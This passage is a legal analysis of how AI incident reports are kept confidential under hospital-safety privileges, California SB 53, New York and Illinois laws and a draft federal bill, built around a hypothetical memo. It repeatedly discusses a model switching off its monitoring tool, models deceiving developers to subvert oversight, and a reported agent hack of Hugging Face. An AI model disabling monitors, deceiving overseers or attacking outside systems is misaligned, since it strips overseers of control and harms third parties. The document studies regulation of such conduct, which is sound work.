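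In 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, giving patients access to a provider's records of any "adverse medical incident". This includes incidents involving other patients, according to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). An appeals court held that the federal act overrode the amendment, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2017. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that incident reports were not work product because Florida required providers to create and keep them, and Amendment 7 gave patients a right to see them.

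The US Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The American Medical Association objected that decisions like *Charles* can stifle the sharing of safety information (AMA). In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, a later case in Florida's First District Court of Appeal, a hospital again argued that the federal privilege protected a report despite Amendment 7. The patient's side then asked the Florida Supreme Court to reverse the appeals court's decision and keep *Charles*.

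The *Tibbs* rule is well grounded in the act's exclusion of separate records, and without it a hospital could hide a required record by choosing a different database. But it also lets a state narrow a federal privilege by requiring more records. Florida went especially far because Amendment 7 gives patients access to records that other states might keep from them. A careful hospital can write the required report and a separate analysis, but it has to do some of the work twice.

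### Evidence from hospitals

The inspector general of the federal health department surveyed 600 hospitals in 2018, and 474 replied. In HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Among those:

- 97 per cent found the relationship valuable;
- 80 per cent said that feedback had helped prevent future safety events;
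- 83 per cent called the legal protections a very important reason for taking part.

One hospital said its organization had warned members about a malfunctioning medical device. These answers suggest that the privilege attracts hospitals and that some learn from the results. However, the inspector general did not verify the answers, and hospitals that stayed in the program were likely to think well of it.

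A later review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), concluded that the program "has fallen short" of improving safety nationally. Care harmed 27 per cent of hospitalized Medicare patients in 2008 and 25 per cent in 2018. These figures cannot isolate the program's effect, because harm might have increased without it, but they rule out a large national improvement over that decade.

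Hospitals had also failed to record 49 per cent of the harm events that the inspector general's office identified. A hospital that improved its detection would therefore report more events even if it harmed no more patients. The review found that uncertainty about the legal protections still made some hospitals reluctant to share data, which limited how much the privilege could encourage reporting.

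### The protections compared

| Question | NASA's system | Airline programs under part 193 | Patient safety organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | An agency that does not regulate aviation | The regulator | An outside organization that the hospital chooses |
| Can the public see it? | NASA publishes some reports without names | The FAA withholds it, with exceptions | Generally not |
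| Can a regulator use it? | Not in enforcement, except over crimes and accidents | It depends on the program's policy | Generally not, because the privilege covers disciplinary proceedings |
| Can people suing obtain it? | NASA keeps no names and destroys the originals | Yes, under the Comair ruling | Not the privileged analysis, but they can obtain original and separate records |

### The example memo

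Neither system would protect the memo today, because NASA's system and part 193 cover aviation, and the 2005 act protects material from health care providers. But the hospital whose monitor the released model switched off could send its own analysis to a patient safety organization. It could then sue the developer and demand the memo while keeping that analysis privileged.

If Congress set up a system like NASA's for AI, it would best suit part A, the finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool in tests. The test caused no accident, and the developer presumably didn't intend the result. The body running the system could warn other developers without naming the sender. It would have to decide whether publishing part B, the test method, would help more developers than it misled, since someone could train a model to pass the test. It might also have to remove most of part C, the training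 details, to hide the developer's identity.

Part D, which lists the account names and network addresses of the people who tried to copy the model, would be a poor fit because removing the names would make it almost useless for blocking those accounts. Also, if the copying was a crime, a body that followed NASA's rules would send prosecutors the report with the engineer's name still on it.

Congress would also have to adapt the penalty waiver, because the FAA's version is for individuals. An AI developer runs far more tests than a pilot makes flights, so under the five-year condition a single finding against it could remove the waiver for every team in the company. Applying the condition separately to each type of fault might work better, since a company would still face penalties if it repeated a mistake it had promised to fix.

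A version of part 193 would let an AI agency promise in advance to withhold the whole memo from FOIA requesters. The exception for uncorrected dangers would help with part A, because the agency could warn hospitals if the developer released the model without fixing it. But the hospital could still demand the developer's copy in a lawsuit, as the plaintiffs did in the Comair case.

The hospital privilege would protect part C most clearly, if the engineer wrote her explanation for a designated safety organization and sent it there. The test logs behind part A and the server records behind part D would remain available as original records. If the developer used the test method in part B for its ordinary work, the method would also exist separately from the report. State laws that require AI incident reports could put the required facts in part A outside the privilege, as Kentucky's regulation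 did in *Tibbs*.

The "sole purpose" test would also cause difficulty. The developer's best argument for protecting part A under Exemption 4 is that it uses the finding to decide whether to sell the model, but that use would suggest that it did not prepare the finding solely for a safety organization. The developer should therefore keep a short business record of the test result and write the fuller analysis separately, much as a careful hospital would.

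### Removing names in a small industry

The main objection to copying NASA's system for AI is that anonymity depends on having many possible reporters. A report about a missed altitude could come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an anonymous report about an unreleased model could come from only a few places. If one of those companies has just postponed a release, readers may identify it immediately.

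Whether an alert exposes the reporter also depends on whose hazard it describes. NASA could name Los Angeles airport in its alert without exposing the pilot, because the faulty marking belonged to the airport. In the memo, the fault is in the developer's own model. The hospital needs to know which model is dangerous, but naming it would reveal who sent the report.

Removing identifying details has caused difficulty even in a field with thousands of hospitals. The 2005 act called for a national network of databases to hold information from patient safety organizations without identifying patients or providers. The contractor that removes identities was ready to receive data in 2012, but five years later it had released none to the network because the process made the data less useful. The network's public website did not open until June 2019.

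To hide which company reported a fault, an AI reporting body could wait and publish several reports together, or describe only the general type of fault. Waiting would leave other developers exposed to the same problem, and combining three reports from five companies would hide very little. The body could instead send the other developers a detailed warning and publish a vaguer one, although those developers might still guess the source.

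Anonymity would work better for an individual engineer who reported without her employer's approval. Outsiders might guess the company but not which of its employees wrote the report. Her managers might recognise the test, though, so she would also need protection from retaliation.

A legal privilege protects a company's own report more dependably than anonymity does, because it still applies after readers guess the source. The hospital's lawyers could know who wrote the analysis and still be unable to use it in court. The privilege would not protect the developer from bad publicity, and lawyers who guessed the source correctly would know whose test logs to demand.

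## State AI laws: incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to the government in confidence. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three exempt the reports from public-records requests, but none shields developers from liability for the harm a report describes.

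### What California developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must report any "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds:

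- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

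A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

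These thresholds exclude most near misses. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have covered more of them. That version set a higher casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk, at more than 100 people. But it would have counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and a model's deception of its developer even if it wasn't shown to increase catastrophic risk.

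The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the office must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

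Because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

### What section 22757.13(f) protects

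Section 22757.13(f) exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, reports of risk assessments from internal use, and reports by "covered employees". Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law forbids developers from retaliating against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

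As under FOIA's Exemption 3, the developer doesn't have to show that a report is commercial or that releasing it would cause harm. The exemption also covers the whole report, whereas CISA 2015 protects only the passages that qualify.

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on access to government records. The legislature justified this one on the ground that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not argue, as supporters of the federal laws on voluntary reporting did, that secrecy would make companies more candid. That argument would have been weak here, since the law compels developers to report.

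The exemption means the office does not have to release an incident report, but nothing in SB 53 forbids officials from releasing one. The federal Trade Secrets Act, which fills a similar gap in FOIA, applies only to federal employees. The need-to-know rule gives the internal-use summaries stronger protection.

Urgent warnings also have weaker legal protection. Subdivision (f) covers incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, but a developer might send its 24-hour warning to a police department. The confidentiality of that warning would depend on California's ordinary public-records exemptions, such as those for police investigations.

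### What the exemption leaves open

**Onward sharing.** The office or the attorney general may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but can still send the reports. The clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so a developer could argue that the office has no authority to share them.

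A copy that reaches a federal agency becomes subject to FOIA. Exemption 3 requires a federal statute, so SB 53 does not qualify, and the developer would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators' copies may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets.

**Enforcement.** California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that:

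- fails to report an incident;
- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- breaks its own published safety framework.

No clause stops the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence of one of these violations or in a case under another law. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general has the power to transmit them, which implies access. A developer that files on time to avoid one penalty may therefore supply evidence for another. This risk is practical because the attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its safety claims.

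**Lawsuits.** SB 53 creates no evidentiary privilege for incident reports, and it provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A hospital harmed in an incident could therefore sue the developer and demand the developer's copy of the report. California's Office of Emergency Services might resist a subpoena for its own copy under the state's general privilege for official information, but that privilege would not protect the developer's copy.

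The act also has no non-waiver rule. A developer that sends a trade secret to the state in confidence, because the law requires it, has a good argument that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret. The argument is weaker for details the law did not require. The engineer should also leave legal advice out of the report.

SB 53 requires confidential reporting without shielding developers from the consequences. Developers can't lawfully withhold an incident to avoid a lawsuit, but they are the ones who first decide whether an event counts as an incident. Phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave room for judgement, and a lawyer who expects litigation has a reason to read them narrowly. The maximum penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Another California bill, SB 813, offers developers some relief from lawsuits.

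### Published documents and annual summaries

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk.

A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators and people suing the developer could therefore still ask a court for that version. The redaction rule applies only to documents that the developer publishes, so it does not let the developer redact incident reports to the state.

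According to Bennett's analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, with redactions, and to send incident reports to the attorney general. Under the final law, developers send both to the Office of Emergency Services, and neither will be public.

From 1 January 2027, the office must report annually to the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for covered employees' reports. Because the industry is so small, the office may have to keep its summaries vague, especially if there are only one or two incidents to aggregate in a year.

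### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The main difference is the deadline. Hochul had proposed 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators wanted 72 hours and prevailed. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer might have to report before it understands the cause, although it can amend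 the report later.

New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law. The office may send either to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. The exemption expressly covers the copies the office sends, whereas in California this must be inferred from the law. But New York's exemption applies only to its own records law, so it would not bind a federal agency.

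The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, claims that the law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's. The enacted text expands access for officials but not for the public. However, the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) lets the office consider new reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it has happened. The office could therefore try to make developers publish some of the facts in their confidential reports.

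Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring the developer to send its report to the state attorney general, who enforces the law, as well as to the emergency management agency. The deadline is 72 hours, as in New York.

SB 315 is also the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check each year whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted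 copy, and send the redacted copy to both state bodies.

Illinois also exempts the full audit report and the auditor's working papers from its public-records law if officials obtain them. But the state doesn't make them privileged in court, so people suing the developer could subpoena the auditor. The FTC's plan to demand information from METR shows that outside evaluators attract demands for information. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the auditor takes away.

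The Illinois exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers employee reports made "under Section 30", but the rules for employees who report dangers are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about the act's relationship to other laws. A judge would probably correct the mistake, since the exemption would otherwise protect nothing, but an employee can't be certain of that.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
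|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Exempt from the state's public-records law | Incident reports, internal-use assessments and covered employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use assessments, including copies sent to other government bodies | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, unredacted audits, auditors' working papers and, despite the apparent error, employee reports |
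| Bar on use by the attorney general | None | None | None |
| Privilege in lawsuits | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Anonymised annual reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |

New York and Illinois both state that their acts create no private right to sue over a violation, so the hospital couldn't sue a developer merely for reporting late. Both also preserve existing remedies, as California does, so the hospital could still sue over the harm itself. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a developer may argue in court that someone else was responsible, but this provision gives no immunity.

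Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models operate throughout the country. From January, these developers will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. After one incident, at least four government offices could hold copies of a developer's report, and each state's exemption would protect the report only from records requests under that state's law.

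All three laws also let a developer meet its reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. A federal draft contains similar duties. In California, a developer that chose this route might report only to the federal government, and FOIA rather than subdivision (f) would then govern access to the report. New York would still require a copy of the report.

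### The example memo in California

Suppose the developer in the example has more than $500 million in revenue and its unreleased model is large enough to count as a frontier model. The engineer must first decide whether part A, the finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool in tests, describes a critical safety incident.

The finding doesn't count if the tests were designed to see whether the model would deceive its developer and switch off its monitor. It might count if the model switched off the monitor during an unrelated test, such as a programming exercise, but only if the model used deception and its behaviour showed a materially increased risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion. A model that openly disabled the monitor because it was slowing down a task would probably not meet the definition.

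If part A qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal that accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. The office must review the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to warn other developers. A reporter who requested the memo from the office would have no right to it.

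The statute requires only a short statement of the incident, so the engineer can leave out the test method in part B and the training details in part C. If she included them, subdivision (f) would probably exempt them as part of the report. But any agency that received the report could see them, so she has little reason to include them unless officials need them to respond.

If part A does not qualify as a critical safety incident, reporting it voluntarily may be riskier than reporting a real incident. Subdivision (f) exempts "a report of a critical safety incident", and a journalist could argue that this does not cover a report of something less serious. The developer would then need one of the ordinary exemptions in California's records law. For models below the frontier threshold, SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only of critical safety incidents. It has no general channel for near misses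 like the one NASA runs for pilots.

The quarterly summary may be a better place for part A, because the exemption and the need-to-know rule both apply there and a finding does not have to qualify as an incident to be included. A large developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. If the developer uses the unreleased model internally and has assessed that risk, it can describe the finding in its summary. If the developer has only tested the model, it is less clear that the summary covers the finding.

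The engineer could also report the finding herself. She is probably a covered employee if her job includes managing the risk of such incidents. She could report to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and her report would be exempt. So in some cases, an employee's report about a near miss would be more clearly protected than the company's own.

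Part D, which lists the outsiders who tried to copy the model, doesn't qualify as an incident report because copying a model by questioning it doesn't involve access to its weights. Even stealing the weights counts only if someone is injured or killed. CISA 2015 remains the better route for sharing Part D.

If the released model instead switched off the hospital's monitor and a patient died, the developer might have to report a loss of control that caused a death. It might also have to warn an authority within 24 hours if other patients were in imminent danger. The law is therefore much more likely to require a report after an injury than after the test that could have prevented it.

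### Whether developers have filed any reports

No incident report filed under SB 53 seems to have become public. California's portal page gives no count, and the first annual summary is not due until January. Developers may have filed reports that the exemption keeps confidential, or they may have had no incidents that met the definition.

SB 53 didn't cover the best-known incident of 2026, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the hack isn't known to have killed or injured anyone or done $1 billion of damage, and the law's fourth category of incident concerns models that deceive their own developers, not models that attack outsiders. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho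 that the veto was a mistake.

Enforcement is hard to observe too. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If legislators also required developers to report such conduct, the state would learn of more incidents, and the existing exemption would keep those reports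 from the public too.

California may revise the law soon. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. That review does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face hack.

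### The dispute over secrecy

Developers' main interest in secrecy is commercial. CalMatters describes trade-secret claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models, and SB 53 accounts for trade secrets in its rules on redaction, transmission and annual summaries. Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July version of the bill. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the final law.

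Developers and safety groups can also both defend secrecy on safety grounds. A report on how a model evaded its monitor could help someone else build a model that does the same, and early publication could help an attacker before the developer has repaired the fault. The legislature's own justification is similar. The argument is persuasive for parts B and C of the memo, but less so for a plain statement that a model switched off its monitor.

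Safety groups have generally wanted more disclosure than the final version of California's SB 53 provides. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill when it still required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, told CalMatters he hoped a separate California law on training data would add transparency. In Illinois, supporters argued that the public had relied on trust for too long, and Senate Democrats presented the published audits as part of the remedy.

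Open-government groups do not appear to have published a detailed case against the exemption, but it is open to two objections. The legislature found only that these reports "may" contain dangerous information, yet it exempted all of them in full. The exemption also has no end date, so a harmless report about a fault that the developer fixed years ago stays exempt.

A narrower exemption could let the office withhold dangerous details and trade secrets but require it to release a short account of each incident once the developer had fixed the problem. The public would probably learn more from these accounts than from an aggregated summary. But a public account could prompt lawsuits, which would give developers another reason to decide that an ambiguous event was not an incident. Legislators could reduce that incentive by defining incidents more precisely, or by making the developer's analysis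 privileged while leaving the underlying logs available to the courts.

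## Reports to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A developer that wants to tell the federal government about a faulty model would most naturally go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. But the centre lacks formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It therefore has no founding statute that could require officials to keep developers' information secret. A June 2026 draft bill would have supplied such a statute and barred the use of the information to regulate the company that shared it.

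### What developers give the centre

CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

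The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before the public can use them, and CIO Dive reports that the center will keep assessing them after release. The agreements also cover research on what the models can do and how to secure them. According to NIST, the commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

CAISI can therefore learn about a fault from the developer, as in the engineer's example memo, or discover it while testing the model. The difference matters because Exemption 4 of FOIA covers only information that the government obtained from someone else.

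### Whether the agreements are cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement would give a developer more protection than an ordinary contract. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code lets a federal laboratory sign one with a company. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, and the company contributes resources of its own to a specified research project. The statute has two rules on confidentiality:

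- The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company under the agreement.
- For up to five years, the government may protect information that the joint research produces, if that information would have counted as a trade secret or as confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. This protection can include an exemption from FOIA.

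The first rule adds little to Exemption 4, because the Trade Secrets Act already forbids officials from releasing most of the same material. The second could matter much more, because it could cover findings by CAISI's staff that Exemption 4 might not, such as a discovery that the model switches off its monitor. But the rule leaves the decision to officials, and the finding would have to be commercial in nature.

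It is unclear whether any of CAISI's agreements takes this form. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do together. The label suggests that these are not cooperative research agreements but doesn't rule it out, because the statute defines such agreements by what each side contributes, not by their title. A developer's lawyer should check whether the agreement refers to section 3710a. If it doesn't, it is safest to assume that the developer has only Exemption 4 and whatever the contract promises.

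### The example memo today

A contract cannot create an exemption from FOIA, but a written promise of confidentiality can help a developer use Exemption 4 because it is good evidence that the developer gave the information under an assurance of privacy. The engineer should therefore send the memo under the agreement and say so on the first page. If she emails it to an official she knows instead, a reporter could argue that the promise doesn't apply.

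The test method (part B) and the training details (part C) would probably be protected from disclosure under FOIA. The finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool (part A) would be protected only if it counted as commercial. Protection for the outsiders' account names and network addresses (part D) would depend mainly on CISA 2015.

No general rule stops CAISI from passing part A to the FTC or another regulator. The agreement might forbid it, so the developer should check its terms. A confidentiality clause would not prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

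The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same limit, as do developers' pledges to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These are not statutes, so any confidentiality promises they contain can't exempt a document from FOIA or keep it out of court. FOIA doesn't cover a private evaluator's files, but a subpoena could, and a court could order an evaluator to testify even if they had kept no copy of the memo.

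### The shield in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would establish CAISI by statute in a new section 5304 of an existing law on AI. Subsection (d) deals with information that a "covered entity" gives the centre under subsection (c), which lists the centre's duties. It has three rules:

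- Exemption 3 of FOIA covers the information.
- Nobody may make the information public unless the covered entity consents.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government may use it "to regulate an activity of such entity with respect to which such information relates".

The first rule would help the developer most with part A, because nobody would have to decide whether a finding about dangerous behaviour is commercial. Covered entities include private companies and nonprofits, so both a developer and an outside evaluator such as METR would qualify. An engineer who reported without her employer's approval probably would not qualify, because she is not one of the listed kinds of entity.

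Section 5304(d) bars regulatory use more broadly than CISA 2015 does, because it lacks two limits in that law. CISA 2015 protects only "lawful" activities, and it lets agencies with authority over cybersecurity use the information to help write rules. If Commerce read the memo and then required every developer to test for the same fault, the rule would regulate an activity of the company that sent the memo. That company could then argue that Commerce had broken the law by using the memo.

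CISA 2015 expressly bars enforcement actions, but section 5304(d) mentions only regulation. A state attorney general could argue that a lawsuit over deceptive advertising enforces an existing law rather than regulating the developer. The developer would reply that penalties are the usual way to regulate a company. The drafters could have prevented this dispute by copying CISA 2015's reference to enforcement action.

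The draft also omits the Critical Infrastructure Information Act's rule that officials may use the same facts if they obtain them independently. Section 5304(d) restricts the use of "information" without limiting the restriction to the copy CAISI holds. If the FTC found the test result in the developer's own logs, the developer could claim that this was the same information it had given CAISI. A judge would probably reject the claim, since it would let a company stop regulators from using any fact by sending it to CAISI, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

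The rule against publication has no exception for emergencies. If a released model were switching off hospital monitors, CAISI could not issue a public warning based on the developer's memo without the developer's consent. It could perhaps warn the hospitals privately. A health regulator could also tell hospitals to stop using the model, because the bar protects only the activities of the company that supplied the information, and the hospitals are its customers.

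The subsection creates no evidentiary privilege. A judge might read its ban on making information "public" the way the judge in the Comair case read the aviation statute, as permitting disclosure to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order. The subsection also has no non-waiver rule for trade secrets or legal advice, and no penalty for officials who leak.

Section 5304 would also expire three years after enactment, and it doesn't say what would happen to information that the centre already held. CISA 2015, by contrast, continues to protect what companies shared while it was in force. Once section 5304 expired, a reporter could request the memo and argue that no Exemption 3 statute covered it any longer. The developer would then have to rely on Exemption 4 again.

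### Audit reports and referrals for enforcement

The same section gives CAISI a second role that is hard to reconcile with the shield. Section 112 of the draft would require large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to hire independent verification organizations. CAISI would license these auditors, receive their reports and refer matters to the US attorney general or to other federal agencies with relevant powers. Receiving audit results is one of the duties in subsection (c), so on a literal reading the shield covers them. The government could then hardly use the results to fine a company, because the shield bars it from using covered information to regulate that company.

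However, the bar protects only an activity of "such entity", meaning the entity that provided the information. If an auditor sends CAISI a report on a developer, that entity is the auditor. The bar would then stop the government from using the report to regulate the auditor, but the government could still use it against the developer.

The developer must also send a post-audit report that summarises the findings and its response to them. The bar on regulatory use applies much more clearly to this report. But section 112 sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in the post-audit report, and a prosecutor can't prove that a report is false without using it. Judges try not to read one clause so that it defeats another, and here the duty to refer cases and the bar are in the same section. A judge would therefore probably hold that the bar doesn't block enforcement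 of the audit rules. The developer could still argue that it does, and the daily penalties would give it reason to.

CAISI must also publish periodic summaries of the audit findings, with whatever redactions its director considers necessary. However, the shield seems to require the developer's consent before CAISI publishes the same material. An aggregate figure might not count as the developer's information, but with so few large developers it could easily reveal whose model had failed. The draft doesn't specify whether the director or the developer would make the final decision on publication.

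One sentence could resolve most of these conflicts, by limiting subsection (d) to information that a company provides voluntarily.

### Confidentiality inside section 112

Section 112 has confidentiality rules of its own, which apply at each stage of an audit.

The auditor can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security and confidentiality conditions, but must tailor them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditor must describe any serious restriction in its report. CAISI must set up a secure way to submit reports and a process for protecting trade secrets, and it can ask for the full report and supporting material. The developer and the auditor must both keep unredacted copies for at least five years, so people suing the developer could also seek copies from either of them.

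Subsection (o) exempts audit reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA once the centre has them. Since 2009, a new statute has had to cite Exemption 3 specifically, but subsection (o) cites only FOIA as a whole, so a requester could argue that it doesn't qualify. The argument would probably fail, because Congress can override its own earlier rule and the meaning of subsection (o) is plain. The drafters could still avoid it by adding a few characters to cite the right paragraph, as section 5304(d) does.

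The section also protects auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have audited. This immunity does not cover developers, and a court could still order an auditor to hand over documents in a case between other parties.

### Whether incident reports are exempt from FOIA

Section 111 would require developers with revenue above $50 million to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would also report on the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. The centre's director would have to provide a confidential way to submit these reports and limit access to staff with "a specific need to know".

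The section doesn't mention FOIA. A developer could look for an exemption in three places:

1. The shield in section 5304(d). It covers information provided under CAISI's list of duties, and receiving incident reports is not on that list. The draft's clauses on funding also name section 111 separately from section 5304, which suggests that the drafters considered them distinct. The shield therefore probably doesn't apply.
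2. The need-to-know rule itself. It tells officials to restrict access, but it does not cite Exemption 3, so it almost certainly fails the test for statutes passed since 2009.
3. Exemption 4. The promise of a confidential channel would count as an assurance of privacy, but the developer would still have to show that each part of the report was a trade secret or was commercial.

Incident reports therefore depend on Exemption 4, as they would if a developer volunteered them today. The omission may be an oversight, since the drafters did exempt a compulsory report in subsection (o). Incident reports would have less protection from federal records requests than the audits have, and less than California law gives the same kind of report.

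### When state attorneys general opt in

State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and the reports on internal use. They could also receive the auditors' reports. Those who chose to receive the incident reports could sue a developer for violating section 111, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors apparently intended officials to act on the information they received. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states that developers would "report safety incidents to federal and state regulators". Section 111 also would not limit an attorney general to pursuing violations of that section. The draft preserves generally applicable state laws, so an attorney general could use an incident report in a consumer-protection case like those already pending against OpenAI.

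FOIA doesn't apply to the states, so neither Exemption 4 nor subsection (o) would directly protect the copies states receive. Section 121 of the draft leaves the handling of that information to state law, but it would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law.

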